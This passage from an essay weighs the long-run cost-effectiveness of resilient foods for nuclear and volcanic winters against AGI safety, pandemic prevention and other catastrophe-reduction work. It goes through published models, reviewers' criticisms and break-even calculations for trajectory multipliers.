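| Expert, with the survey's loss per shortfall | 0.035% | 0.12% | 77% |

In the survey version, most of the danger comes from the smaller shock, because it is five times as likely as nuclear war and does almost a third as much lasting harm. In the expert version, the smaller shock hardly matters. Swapping a single input, the loss from each shortfall, reverses the pattern in both versions, as the last two rows show. Denkenberger and colleagues also found that this input affected the survey version's results more than any other. The expert version was most sensitive to the probability of nuclear war.

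A 10% shortfall would be very unlikely to kill everyone, so a 13% loss of the future's potential has to come about indirectly. Hunger might destabilise governments and lead to nuclear war, for example. But if that explained the whole 13%, and each war reduced the future's potential by 42%, about 31% of shortfalls would have to end in nuclear war. With shortfalls at 3% a year, they alone would cause nuclear wars at a rate of 0.9% a year, about 1.5 times the rate the model uses for nuclear war. The respondents must therefore expect either far more nuclear wars than the model's rate implies or a large, lasting loss from shortfalls that don't lead to nuclear war.

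Sandberg's 0.03% would make sense if lasting damage grows much faster than immediate damage, so that losing a tenth of the harvest does far less than a tenth of the lasting harm of losing all of it. This figure seems more plausible than 13% for a shock that leaves most institutions intact. The invented calculation in the earlier discussion of AI values gave 1.2%, between the two, but no study has measured any of its inputs either. The two versions differ on this input by a factor of more than 400, almost entirely because of different judgements about trajectory effects.

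### Moral hazard

A government that expects to feed its people through a nuclear winter might worry less about causing one. Denkenberger and colleagues doubt that a leader deciding whether to launch missiles would think much about famine in countries outside the war. They give more weight to the possibility that governments would keep larger arsenals.

Denkenberger and colleagues base their estimate of this effect on the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. Those studies raised the expected death toll roughly tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended. Denkenberger and colleagues suppose that this lowered the potential damage by only about 10%, because the least destructive weapons would be cut first. On these figures, a rise of about 1,000% in perceived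 harm led to a 10% fall in potential damage, a ratio of 0.01, from which they derive a deduction of 1%. The survey version raises this to 4% to allow for error. The expert version lowers it to 0.4%, because the Soviet Union also cut weapons for lack of money.

One episode can't establish such a ratio. The deduction also leaves out the worst case, because removing a few per cent of the programme's benefit can never make the programme harmful. But if the programme made war more likely, it would also increase expected deaths from explosions and fires, which no food plan can prevent. If the programme averts 30% of the lasting loss from a war, it does no net good against war once it makes war 43% more likely, because 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1. With the expert version's 20%, a 25% increase would be enough. A research programme that few leaders will have heard of looks unlikely to have that large an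 effect, but it would be easier to imagine if governments advertised that they could survive a nuclear winter. The problem doesn't arise for volcanic eruptions, because the programme can't make them more likely.

### The comparison with AGI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues chose AGI safety as their benchmark because people who work on existential risk generally consider it a top priority. They adapted an existing model of its cost-effectiveness, which has three steps:

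1. Estimate how much of the future's value AI puts at risk. One method multiplies total existential risk, 16%, by the share that comes from AI, 26%, and gets about 4%. The other is a direct estimate of 8%. With twice as much weight on the first method, the average is a little over 5%.
2. Estimate how much an extra researcher helps. The model expects about 500 safety researchers by the time people build dangerous AGI, and supposes that doubling their work would prevent another 3% of bad outcomes. Each new researcher also attracts others, so hiring one adds 2.3 in the end.
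3. Divide by the cost of a researcher's whole career, about $6 million.

For both causes, Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total spending does the same amount of good. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the money already spent. They assume that AGI safety will receive $3 billion in any case, and compare money beyond that with money for resilient foods, on which people had spent less than $1 million. They report both how many times more cost-effective resilient foods are on average and how confident the model is that they are more cost-effective at all:

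| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times, 98% confident | 100 times, 99% confident |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 times, 92% confident | 10 times, 97% confident |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% confident | 3 times, 93% confident |

The confidence figures come from the published article by Denkenberger and colleagues. For the 100 millionth dollar, they are 86% and 95% in the abstract of an earlier preprint. The expert version's ratio in the same row is 3 in the paper's text and 4 in one of its tables.

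The expert version has a lower ratio but higher confidence because Sandberg's ranges are much narrower. The top of its cost-effectiveness range is about 30 times the bottom, compared with 1,000 times in the survey version, whose average depends partly on a small chance of enormous benefits. The confidence figures measure how often resilient foods are more cost-effective given the chosen ranges. They don't allow for the chance that the ranges are wrong, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty of this kind greatly reduces their overall confidence.

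The top row of the table will also go out of date fastest. If total spending on resilient foods rises from $1 million to $10 million, logarithmic returns make the next dollar only a tenth as valuable. The bottom row is a better guide to whether a large programme is worthwhile, but the advantage it shows for resilient foods is small enough that a different view of AI could remove it. Someone who thought AI put half of the future's value at risk would put the value of AGI safety at about nine times the model's estimate. The 100 millionth dollar for resilient foods would then do less good than a dollar for AGI safety in both versions.

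Denkenberger and colleagues tested how many inputs had to move to the pessimistic end of their ranges before the next dollar was better spent on AGI safety than on resilient foods. It took three such changes in the survey version and five in the expert version. They conclude that the case for spending some money immediately is robust, and they recommend spending most of the roughly $100 million within a few years because the disasters could happen at any time.

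### What the evaluators said

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Taylor, 2023) introduces three evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, gave the paper 80 out of 100. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65 and disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had served on his doctoral committee. Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, gave it 40 and made the most detailed criticisms.

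Bates first objected to using AGI safety as the benchmark. If the estimate for AGI safety is far too low, even a mediocre food programme will look excellent by comparison. The comparison also can't show whether resilient foods do net harm, because the paper considers only cases where both causes help. He would have compared the programme with doing nothing.

The cost estimate troubled him more. He understood the paper to claim that about $86 million could prevent some 40% of the lasting damage from a nuclear war, and called this "prima facie absurd". As he read it, the paper included no money for spreading the knowledge or supplying raw materials, and it assumed that food distribution would survive the war. In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They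 also argued that early work on plans and research would make later production cheaper. If the programme cost ten times as much for the same benefit, the average dollar's advantage over AGI safety would fall from 20 times to 2 times in the survey version, and from 10 times to none in the expert version.

Bates also doubted that the two versions support each other, because the expert version is in effect a survey of one person, Sandberg, who is one of the paper's authors. He suggested leaving out the answers from people with ties to ALLFED to see how much those answers affected the results. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, though they accepted that researchers in such a small field may all have started from the same few early estimates. Janzwood noted that three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which could benefit financially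 from their conclusion. He thought this kind of self-advocacy was common and hard to avoid, since people who know a subject well enough to analyse it often depend on it for funding. He considered disclosure sufficient.

Bates also objects that charity may not be needed to develop resilient foods for the 10% shortfall, in which people would go hungry because food was too expensive. Resilient foods would help these people only if they cost less to produce than the market price of ordinary food at the time. But then companies could make large profits from them, and might develop them without charity. This objection matters most in the survey version, where shortfalls supply most of the benefit. The published reply doesn't address it. One possible answer is that few companies would invest for years in a product that sells only in a rare disaster, especially if they expected governments to limit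 prices during one.

Bates made a similar objection to the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the money goes to inventing a new food, Bates argued, it achieves nothing until the invention is complete, so the first dollar is worth nothing by itself. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme consists of many smaller pieces, and that cheap early research can show which foods deserve more money. Their reply makes diminishing returns plausible, but it doesn't show that the returns are logarithmic, as the figure of 400 times requires.

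Asked for a different benchmark, they compared their result with the least cost-effective grants of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. They assumed those grants buy 0.05 basis points per billion dollars, and claimed that resilient foods were about 10,000 times better, at 500 basis points per billion. They converted the 500 from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future's potential per dollar, but that figure equals 2,000 basis points per billion. The choice of benchmark affects the comparison more than this discrepancy does, since 500 is only about 130 times better than the earlier standard of 3.95 basis points per billion.

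Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to resilient foods because of this paper alone. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they had never meant to recommend this, and had compared resilient foods with AGI safety to show how valuable resilient foods were and attract more money to them. In its own summary of their article, ALLFED makes the bolder claim that resilient foods should be "a top priority" for work on catastrophic and existential risks.

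### An estimate that counts only existential risk

Marie Buhl made a separate estimate in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. She estimated that a series of pilots to show that people could rapidly increase production of resilient foods would reduce existential risk at a cost of about $260 million per basis point. Her 70% interval runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. She spent 15 to 20 hours on the estimate, including revisions after comments from ALLFED staff, and warned that it probably contained mistakes.

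Her calculation starts with an existential risk from nuclear war of about 18 basis points this century. She guessed that the pilots had a 15–60% chance of persuading governments or charities to make strong food plans, and that such plans would remove 5–30% of the risk. She put the cost at $10 million to $100 million. Her simulation gave a different answer each time she ran it, and she took the median of 11 runs. That median is more than five times as high as the figure of about $47 million per basis point calculated from the midpoints of these ranges.

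Buhl thought ALLFED's estimates were about 100 times as optimistic as hers, mainly because ALLFED assumed far more lasting harm from a war. She put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would lead to existential catastrophe at 0.12–2%, whereas the survey version's range for the loss of potential is 1–90%. She also left out 10% shortfalls because she guessed that they added only trivially to existential risk.

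Much of the disagreement may come from what each estimate counts. Buhl mentioned that famine could lead to totalitarianism, but her figure includes only existential catastrophes, so a war that left the future 5% worse would add nothing to it. A trajectory multiplier can correct for this omission. Suppose, for example, that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, near the middle of Buhl's range, and that its total expected loss is Sandberg's 7%. If the pilots reduce every part of the loss in proportion, m is 7 and the price falls to about $37 million per basis point. With the survey's 42%, m is 42 and the price is about $6 million. Trajectory effects could therefore account for a large part of the gap between Buhl and ALLFED, unless the survey's respondents thought extinction or permanent collapse much more likely than she did. These calculations combine different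 people's guesses, so they don't establish the true value of m.

### An estimate built on democracy and income

A comment beneath Buhl's estimate quotes Vasco Grilo's figure of a 37.8 basis point gain from preventing food shocks. *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, Grilo's post, now puts the gain at 37.2, with a range from a loss of 73 to a gain of 199. This is the benefit of completely preventing every food shock from nuclear, volcanic and impact winters between 2024 and 2100, which the post describes as the scale of the problem that resilient foods are meant to solve. The figure isn't comparable with Buhl's because it has no cost attached.

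If a programme cost $80 million, averted 30% of these losses and worked for 20 of the 77 years, it would gain about 2.9 basis points, at roughly $28 million each. That is about 130 times the price in the survey version and about a ninth of Buhl's.

The method behind the figure is more explicit than asking people for a percentage. *Future benefits of mitigating food shocks caused by abrupt sunlight reduction scenarios* (Grilo, 2023) starts from published simulations of how much food each country would lose. It then estimates how food losses would reduce income, how lower income would affect democracy, and how the effect on democracy would change an average of 14 indices of things such as happiness, peace and human development. It weights countries by the size of their economies, on the assumption that richer countries have more influence over the future. All of the estimated benefit therefore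 comes from trajectory change.

His estimates of the value of preventing a food shock fall between the two versions for a small shock and below both for a large one:

| Soot in the stratosphere | Gain from preventing the food shock | Chance that preventing it does harm | Compared with the survey version | Compared with the expert version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 0.2% | 41% | 1.8% as large | 8.1 times as large |
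| 150 million tonnes | 5.5% | 26% | 23% as large | 77% as large |

If these gains replaced the survey version's losses for shortfalls and nuclear war, the smaller shock would account for about 16% of the expected loss instead of 61%. This somewhat supports Sandberg's view that the larger disaster matters more, but not his figure for the smaller one.

Each step in the method is weak. In British data since 1789, yearly changes in income and democracy were, if anything, slightly negatively correlated. Between 1918 and 1919, for example, income per person fell by 7% while the index of democracy rose by half. Grilo also assumes a 25% chance that higher scores on his indices would make the future worse, which is the main reason his ranges include such large losses.

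The country results are even harder to accept. According to *Increase in future potential due to mitigating food shocks*, fully protecting only the United States would gain 45 basis points, more than protecting the whole world, while protecting only China would lose 45. Protection would do harm on average in 59 of the 145 countries. This is because food keeps a country's economy larger, and in the model a larger undemocratic economy means worse values worldwide. Stan Pinsent, who commented on the post, found the conclusion concerning. Grilo replied that he wasn't confident in his measure, but that a world whose richest country was an undemocratic superpower would probably be worse. The conclusion about China is a better reason to distrust the model than to deny anyone food. The model leaves out how letting people starve would affect everyone else's values and relations between the countries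 that build AI.

### Near-term benefits and other disasters

A food programme may be a good use of money even if it never affects the far future. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that, considering only 10% food shortfalls, the programme would cost $0.20 to $400 per expected life saved. Their model's estimate for AGI safety is $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved, counting only people alive at the time of the catastrophe.

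A more recent report from CEARCH, a group that looks for cost-effective ways of doing good, is the *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*. It estimates that a pilot study of one resilient food would prevent 10,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $100,000 spent. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. By this estimate, the pilot would be 14 times as cost-effective as the best charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The report also gives a 53% chance that the pilot is worse than those charities, so the average depends on a minority of very good outcomes.

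CEARCH later found a better option. Pinsent's summary of its report, *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter* (2024), recommends persuading governments in a few important countries to distribute food effectively, keep trading and adapt their farming after a disaster. It estimates that a campaign costing about $1 million would prevent 6,000 deaths on average, or about one per $170. The total benefit would be 24,000 DALYs per $100,000, about 30 times that of a typical charity recommended by GiveWell. A comment defending ALLFED's work objected that this undervalues research, because governments could do harm if they acted before anyone understood how food production and trade would change. None of these figures includes trajectory effects, so someone who doubts every claim about AI values could still accept them.

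People could also prepare for a solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse, which could cut off electricity and stop most industry. In *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of model to plans for surviving such a loss. They estimated a 50–88% probability that spending about $40 million on these plans would be more cost-effective than AGI safety research. A diagram in the paper also shows how a pandemic could lead to the collapse of critical infrastructure and then industrial civilisation, so some of the same preparations could help after a pandemic.

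Despite these results, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote in a preprint of the electricity paper that AGI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their ratios, which concern only the next few tens of millions of dollars, because additional money can do the most good in a neglected cause even if that cause should have a much smaller total budget.

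## When the multiplier changes which work to fund

Anyone who multiplies the value of resilient food should also consider applying the same correction to the alternatives. If every cause's long-run value were five times the value of its effect on existential risk, the correction would not change their ranking. A multiplier changes the ranking only if it differs between the options by enough to outweigh their difference in cost.

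Suppose programme A lowers existential risk at a price of P_A per basis point and programme B does so at P_B. A does more long-run good per dollar if

m_A / m_B > P_A / P_B

If A costs $300 million per basis point and B costs $100 million, A is the better use of money only if its multiplier is more than three times B's. A multiplier of 5 for A is enough if B's is 1, but not if B's is 2.

### Trajectory effects of other causes

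Many causes besides resilience have trajectory effects. AI safety research may prevent takeovers that would have left the future poor but not worthless. Limits on concentrated power may stop a leader from making his values permanent, and preventing a pandemic removes one excuse for emergency rule. Denkenberger wrote in a comment on *Introducing Impact List* (2026) that pandemics and nuclear wars could make global totalitarianism or worse values in AGI more likely, so other work against them would also have long-term benefits. A donor who counts these benefits only for food resilience leaves out part of the value of the other programmes.

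Work against some disasters can still have a larger multiplier than work against others. For work that only prevents a disaster, the approximation 1 + L/p is good enough when *p*, the chance that the disaster ends in existential catastrophe, is small. For larger values of p, the exact form is

m = 1 + (1 − p) × L / p

Unless the future could be worse than nothing, L cannot exceed 100%, so m cannot exceed 1/p.

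Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects estimates that give a rough idea of p. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next 100 years at about 5% and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1%, which makes p one in 50. In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median answers were a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. That makes p about one in five.

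Suppose either disaster would make the future 5% worse if humanity survived it. Then m is about 3.5 for preventing nuclear war and 1.2 for preventing the pandemic. But the pandemic would reduce the future's expected value more, by 24% compared with about 7% for the war. Nuclear war has the higher multiplier mainly because it is so unlikely to end in existential catastrophe. For the same reason, Shulman and Thornley expect a strongly longtermist policy to move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics, though they add that a nuclear war might make the societies that shape the future worse.

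AI takeover may be even more likely to end in existential catastrophe. If half of takeovers ended that way, work that only prevented takeovers could have an m of at most 2. That limit does not apply to AI safety work that also improves futures without a takeover. Forethought's supplement gives the example of choosing which values to align AI with, which could make the future better whether or not humans stay in control.

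### A break-even calculation

Impact List divides donations into 28 causes and estimates the cost of saving a life in each. Its creator relies heavily on language models to combine existing analyses, and users can replace the estimates with their own. The site estimates that AI safety work costs $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per basis point. Buhl's estimate for pilots of resilient food was about $260 million per basis point. If both figures count only existential risk, resilient food does more long-run good per dollar when its multiplier is more than about 2.2 times that of AI safety.

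Language models also produced a separate estimate for ALLFED on the site. It starts from Buhl's figure but assumes that a further donation to a resilient-food organisation would reduce risk by only a third as much per dollar, partly because Buhl worked quickly and estimated the cost of a hypothetical project. That raises the cost to $780 million per basis point, so resilient food needs a multiplier 6.5 times that of AI safety. For disaster preparedness more broadly, the models halved the effect per dollar, which raises the ratio to 13.

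Denkenberger thinks the threefold adjustment goes in the wrong direction. He expects ALLFED's next dollar to do more good than Buhl estimated, because the organization has received little money. ALLFED now concentrates on cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear-winter conditions. He also found the models inconsistent. They marked down pilots when estimating benefits this century because only policy work had an evaluation, but marked down policy work when estimating long-run benefits because only pilots had one. The criticism is fair, although such a quick estimate probably deserves some discount.

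He compared the site's price for AI safety with one from his own earlier models, in which the three-billionth dollar had a median price of $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction, or $250 million per basis point. At that price, Buhl's pilots would need hardly any advantage. The table shows the multiplier that resilient food needs to break even at each pair of prices per basis point:

| Multiplier of AI safety | Food at $260 million, AI safety at $250 million | Food at $260 million, AI safety at $120 million | Food at $780 million, AI safety at $120 million |
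|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 19.5 |

Combining Sandberg's 7% loss from a nuclear war with a 1% chance that the war is existential gave resilient food an m of 7. At the prices in the middle column, that makes food a better buy than AI safety unless AI safety's m is above about 3.2. At those in the last column, food is the better buy only if AI safety has almost no trajectory effects. If survivors' futures lost only 1.2% of their value, as in the invented calculation about AI values, food's m would be about 2.2. In the middle column, food would then roughly break even with AI safety only if AI safety's m were 1.

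These prices come from different methods, and some may already include trajectory effects. Buhl counted only existential catastrophes. The $250 million figure comes from modelling of how much of the future's value AI puts at risk, which could include futures that are merely disappointing. Applying the multiplier to it might count those futures twice. Denkenberger's models of resilient food have included totalitarianism and worse AGI values since 2018, so their prices for food should not get a trajectory multiplier.

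The uncertainty in Buhl's estimate also matters more than any of these adjustments. Her 70% interval for food runs from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion per basis point, against $120 million for AI safety. At the low end, food is more cost-effective even without trajectory effects. At the high end, it is more cost-effective only if its multiplier is more than 22 times AI safety's.

### Rising spending on AI safety

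The price of AI safety probably depends on how much money the field already has. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These figures are now out of date. In the 2026 discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger expected total spending to far exceed the $3 billion his model had assumed, especially if one counts the pay and stock options of safety staff at AI companies. Impact List's creator gives safety work at those companies a weight of 0.3, so the total for 2026 depends heavily on how much of this work one counts.

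If the field were going to receive $10 billion instead of $3 billion, logarithmic returns would raise the price of a basis point from $250 million to about $830 million. Buhl's pilots would then be the better buy even if both multipliers were 1.

But Denkenberger thinks the yearly risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics have risen since he built his model, partly because of AI, while AGI timelines have shortened, leaving fewer years in which resilience might be useful. He guesses, without having calculated it, that the comparison has not changed much overall. AI may also be more dangerous than his model assumed, which would make successful safety research more valuable.

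### Comparing work on quality with work on survival

MacAskill and Trammell make a broader comparison in Forethought's supplement, asking whether to work on the quality of the future, F, or on survival, S. They compare each problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability (how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve). They put the scale of the problem with F at about 100 times that of the problem with S, and guess that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable.

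Multiplied together, these figures favour work on F by a factor of 10 to 1,000. MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". Their caution is sensible, because if the scale ratio were 1.9, the lowest in their range, the least favourable guesses would make extra effort on F about a fifth as valuable as extra effort on S.

MacAskill and Trammell's argument about neglectedness starts from what people already want. US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points. MacAskill and Trammell expect part of this demand to turn into spending as the dangers become clearer. Few people care as much about how a future civilisation will use distant stars. Even a popular cause can contain a neglected problem.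 For example, many people oppose autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups that use AI.

Some readers objected to the $10 million figure in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). One noted that governments spend much more per life on air transport than on preventing disease, which suggests that official values do not closely match what the public wants. Actual spending is a better reason for doubt. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and funding to prevent pandemics has not increased much since, despite COVID-19. If a pandemic that killed over a million Americans did so little to raise spending on prevention, survival may stay more neglected than MacAskill and Trammell expect.

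Work on F may also be less neglected than it looks, because most political movements are trying to improve society in some lasting way. In the same symposium, Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described trajectory changes as roughly long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Because people who want power now will resist such changes, he thought the most neglected ones were those that would not redistribute power until much later.

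Tractability is the weakest part of the case, as MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge. One company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on aligning AI, but rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need governments to agree, and people may oppose the best rules out of self-interest. Some of these questions will arise only after AI has become very capable, so early work on them might prove irrelevant, or AI might later do it better. A new field takes years to build, so it is more likely to help if AGI is at least three years away.

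They also give several reasons why tractability might not be very low. One is that, with logarithmic returns, problems that anyone can make progress on rarely differ enormously in tractability. Suppose each doubling of effort solves 10% of an ordinary problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1%, so solving the first 10% would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original effort. They find two other reasons most persuasive. The first is that fields that look hopeless sometimes turn out not to be. A decade ago, there were few jobs or fundable projects in work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens, and now dozens of organisations work on them. The second is that early work can build up a field of people who are ready when better approaches become clear, as much early work on AI safety did. But AI safety and biosecurity are fields that succeeded,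 and a fair test would also include fields that looked equally unpromising and stayed that way.

No measurement supports the factor of 10 to 100. In March 2025, MacAskill thought that neglectedness outweighed tractability, while the August supplement says they roughly cancel. Neither estimate can serve as a multiplier for resilience, because both describe work aimed directly at F. That work may be much easier or harder than protecting F by preventing hunger.

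### How many kinds of action have large long-run value

A donor might doubt that there are enough ways to improve F to matter. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two views in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. On the minimal view, it is extremely important for the far future that a few decision-makers put more resources into reducing existential risks from technology. On the expansive view, many different kinds of action greatly improve the far future, and would still do so even if society spent more than half its income on them.

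Greaves and Tarsney find the minimal view much better supported, though they do not reject the other. It is obvious how extinction would last forever, but not how a change to values or institutions would, and talented people have been trying to make such changes for thousands of years in hundreds of competing directions. They see more promise in investing money for future philanthropists and speeding up the settlement of space. They also think some indirect ways of reducing existential risk plausibly deserve more money, such as improving health systems in poor countries so that doctors detect pandemics sooner.

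Greaves and Tarsney suggest that when the evidence is ambiguous, perhaps people should start from a confident belief that any one choice barely affects the far future, and revise it only slightly. If a funder gave a speculative m of 5 one tenth of the weight and an m of 1 the rest, she would use 1.4. Greaves and Tarsney also report MacAskill's reply that the case for ignoring such effects depends on equally subjective probabilities. Together, these points support a multiplier somewhat above 1, but not one large enough to decide most comparisons.

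Even a modest multiplier can change how much money a cause should get without moving it up the ranking. Greaves and Tarsney imagine that the world spends 0.001% of its income on reducing existential risk and the rest on consumption, with logarithmic returns to both. If an extra dollar for reducing existential risk does 10 times as much good as one given to the world's poorest people, the best budget for existential risk is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best budget is about 71%. By the same calculation, an m of 5 that raised the ratio from 10 to 50 would increase the best budget from about 0.25% to about 1.2%.

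### The 2025 debate on the EA Forum

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) put a similar choice to readers, asking whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "At the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. People voted on a scale between agreement and disagreement. The organiser's wrap-up, *Best of*, showed the final vote as an image, without percentages in the text.

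A tally would be hard to interpret anyway, because voters answered different questions. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), "our" covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds. If AI killed every human and built its own civilisation, that would count as survival, so most AI safety work would count as improving the future. At least one voter chose to ignore this definition. In the symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense well below 1% this century. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, thought that without one, misaligned AI was about 90% likely to destroy the biosphere. They disagreed about what AI would do and whether the AI left behind would count as life.

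The best argument for the side that favoured preventing extinction was that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements in values and institutions can fade unless something locks them in. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen made this argument in Tremlett's symposium. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

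On the other side, the low probability of total extinction limits how much good preventing it could do. Derek Shiller added in Tremlett's thread that almost everyone has a reason to fear extinction, while few people are working out how to reach a worthwhile future. Several voters who accepted that improving the future mattered more still put extinction first because they thought it was more tractable. Peter Wildeford questioned the choice itself, since much policy work on global catastrophes covers many threats besides extinction. For example, the same resilient food plan could prevent a collapse in one scenario and an authoritarian government in another.

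### Spending that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies

Governments can avoid most of this dispute. Shulman and Thornley argue that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They consider a set of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Their calculation has four steps:

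1. They assume that the programmes lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
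4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

The programmes would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years for a benefit worth nearly $2,000. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of that benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-point fall in risk more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the costs. If they also value each life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

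Everything else depends on the assumed fall in risk, which they defend only by calling it a low bar. The higher figure of 0.5 percentage points looks optimistic, because it would remove more than a quarter of the total risk, which they put at about 1.85% for the decade. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise is for biological threats, which account for only about a sixth of the risk in their calculation, though they admit that this share is too low because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions without being existential. A fall of 0.1 points would be easier to achieve. The pandemic programmes also have a separate justification. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those programmes would cost.

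Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because it would already fund the best measures and further ones would achieve less. Suppose engineered pathogens have a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if they do. The total risk is then 1%. Making research safer, if it halves the chance of an outbreak, removes 0.5 percentage points. A detection system that halves the danger from an outbreak would also remove 0.5 points by itself, but only 0.25 once research is safer.

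Refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation are an exception. They would save few people alive today, so their value depends almost entirely on the far future. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much that future is worth to them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

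A donor choosing between AI safety and resilient food for the sake of the far future needs to estimate both multipliers, unless their prices differ greatly. But a government can fund pandemic prevention that pays for itself within a decade without deciding how a pandemic might affect the values of AGI. A donor who wants to save lives soon can judge CEARCH's proposed campaign on nuclear and volcanic winters by its estimated cost of about $170 per death prevented. Someone choosing between two food pilots that would protect the same people from the same disasters can pick the one that would feed more of them per dollar, because the multiplier would be about the same for both.
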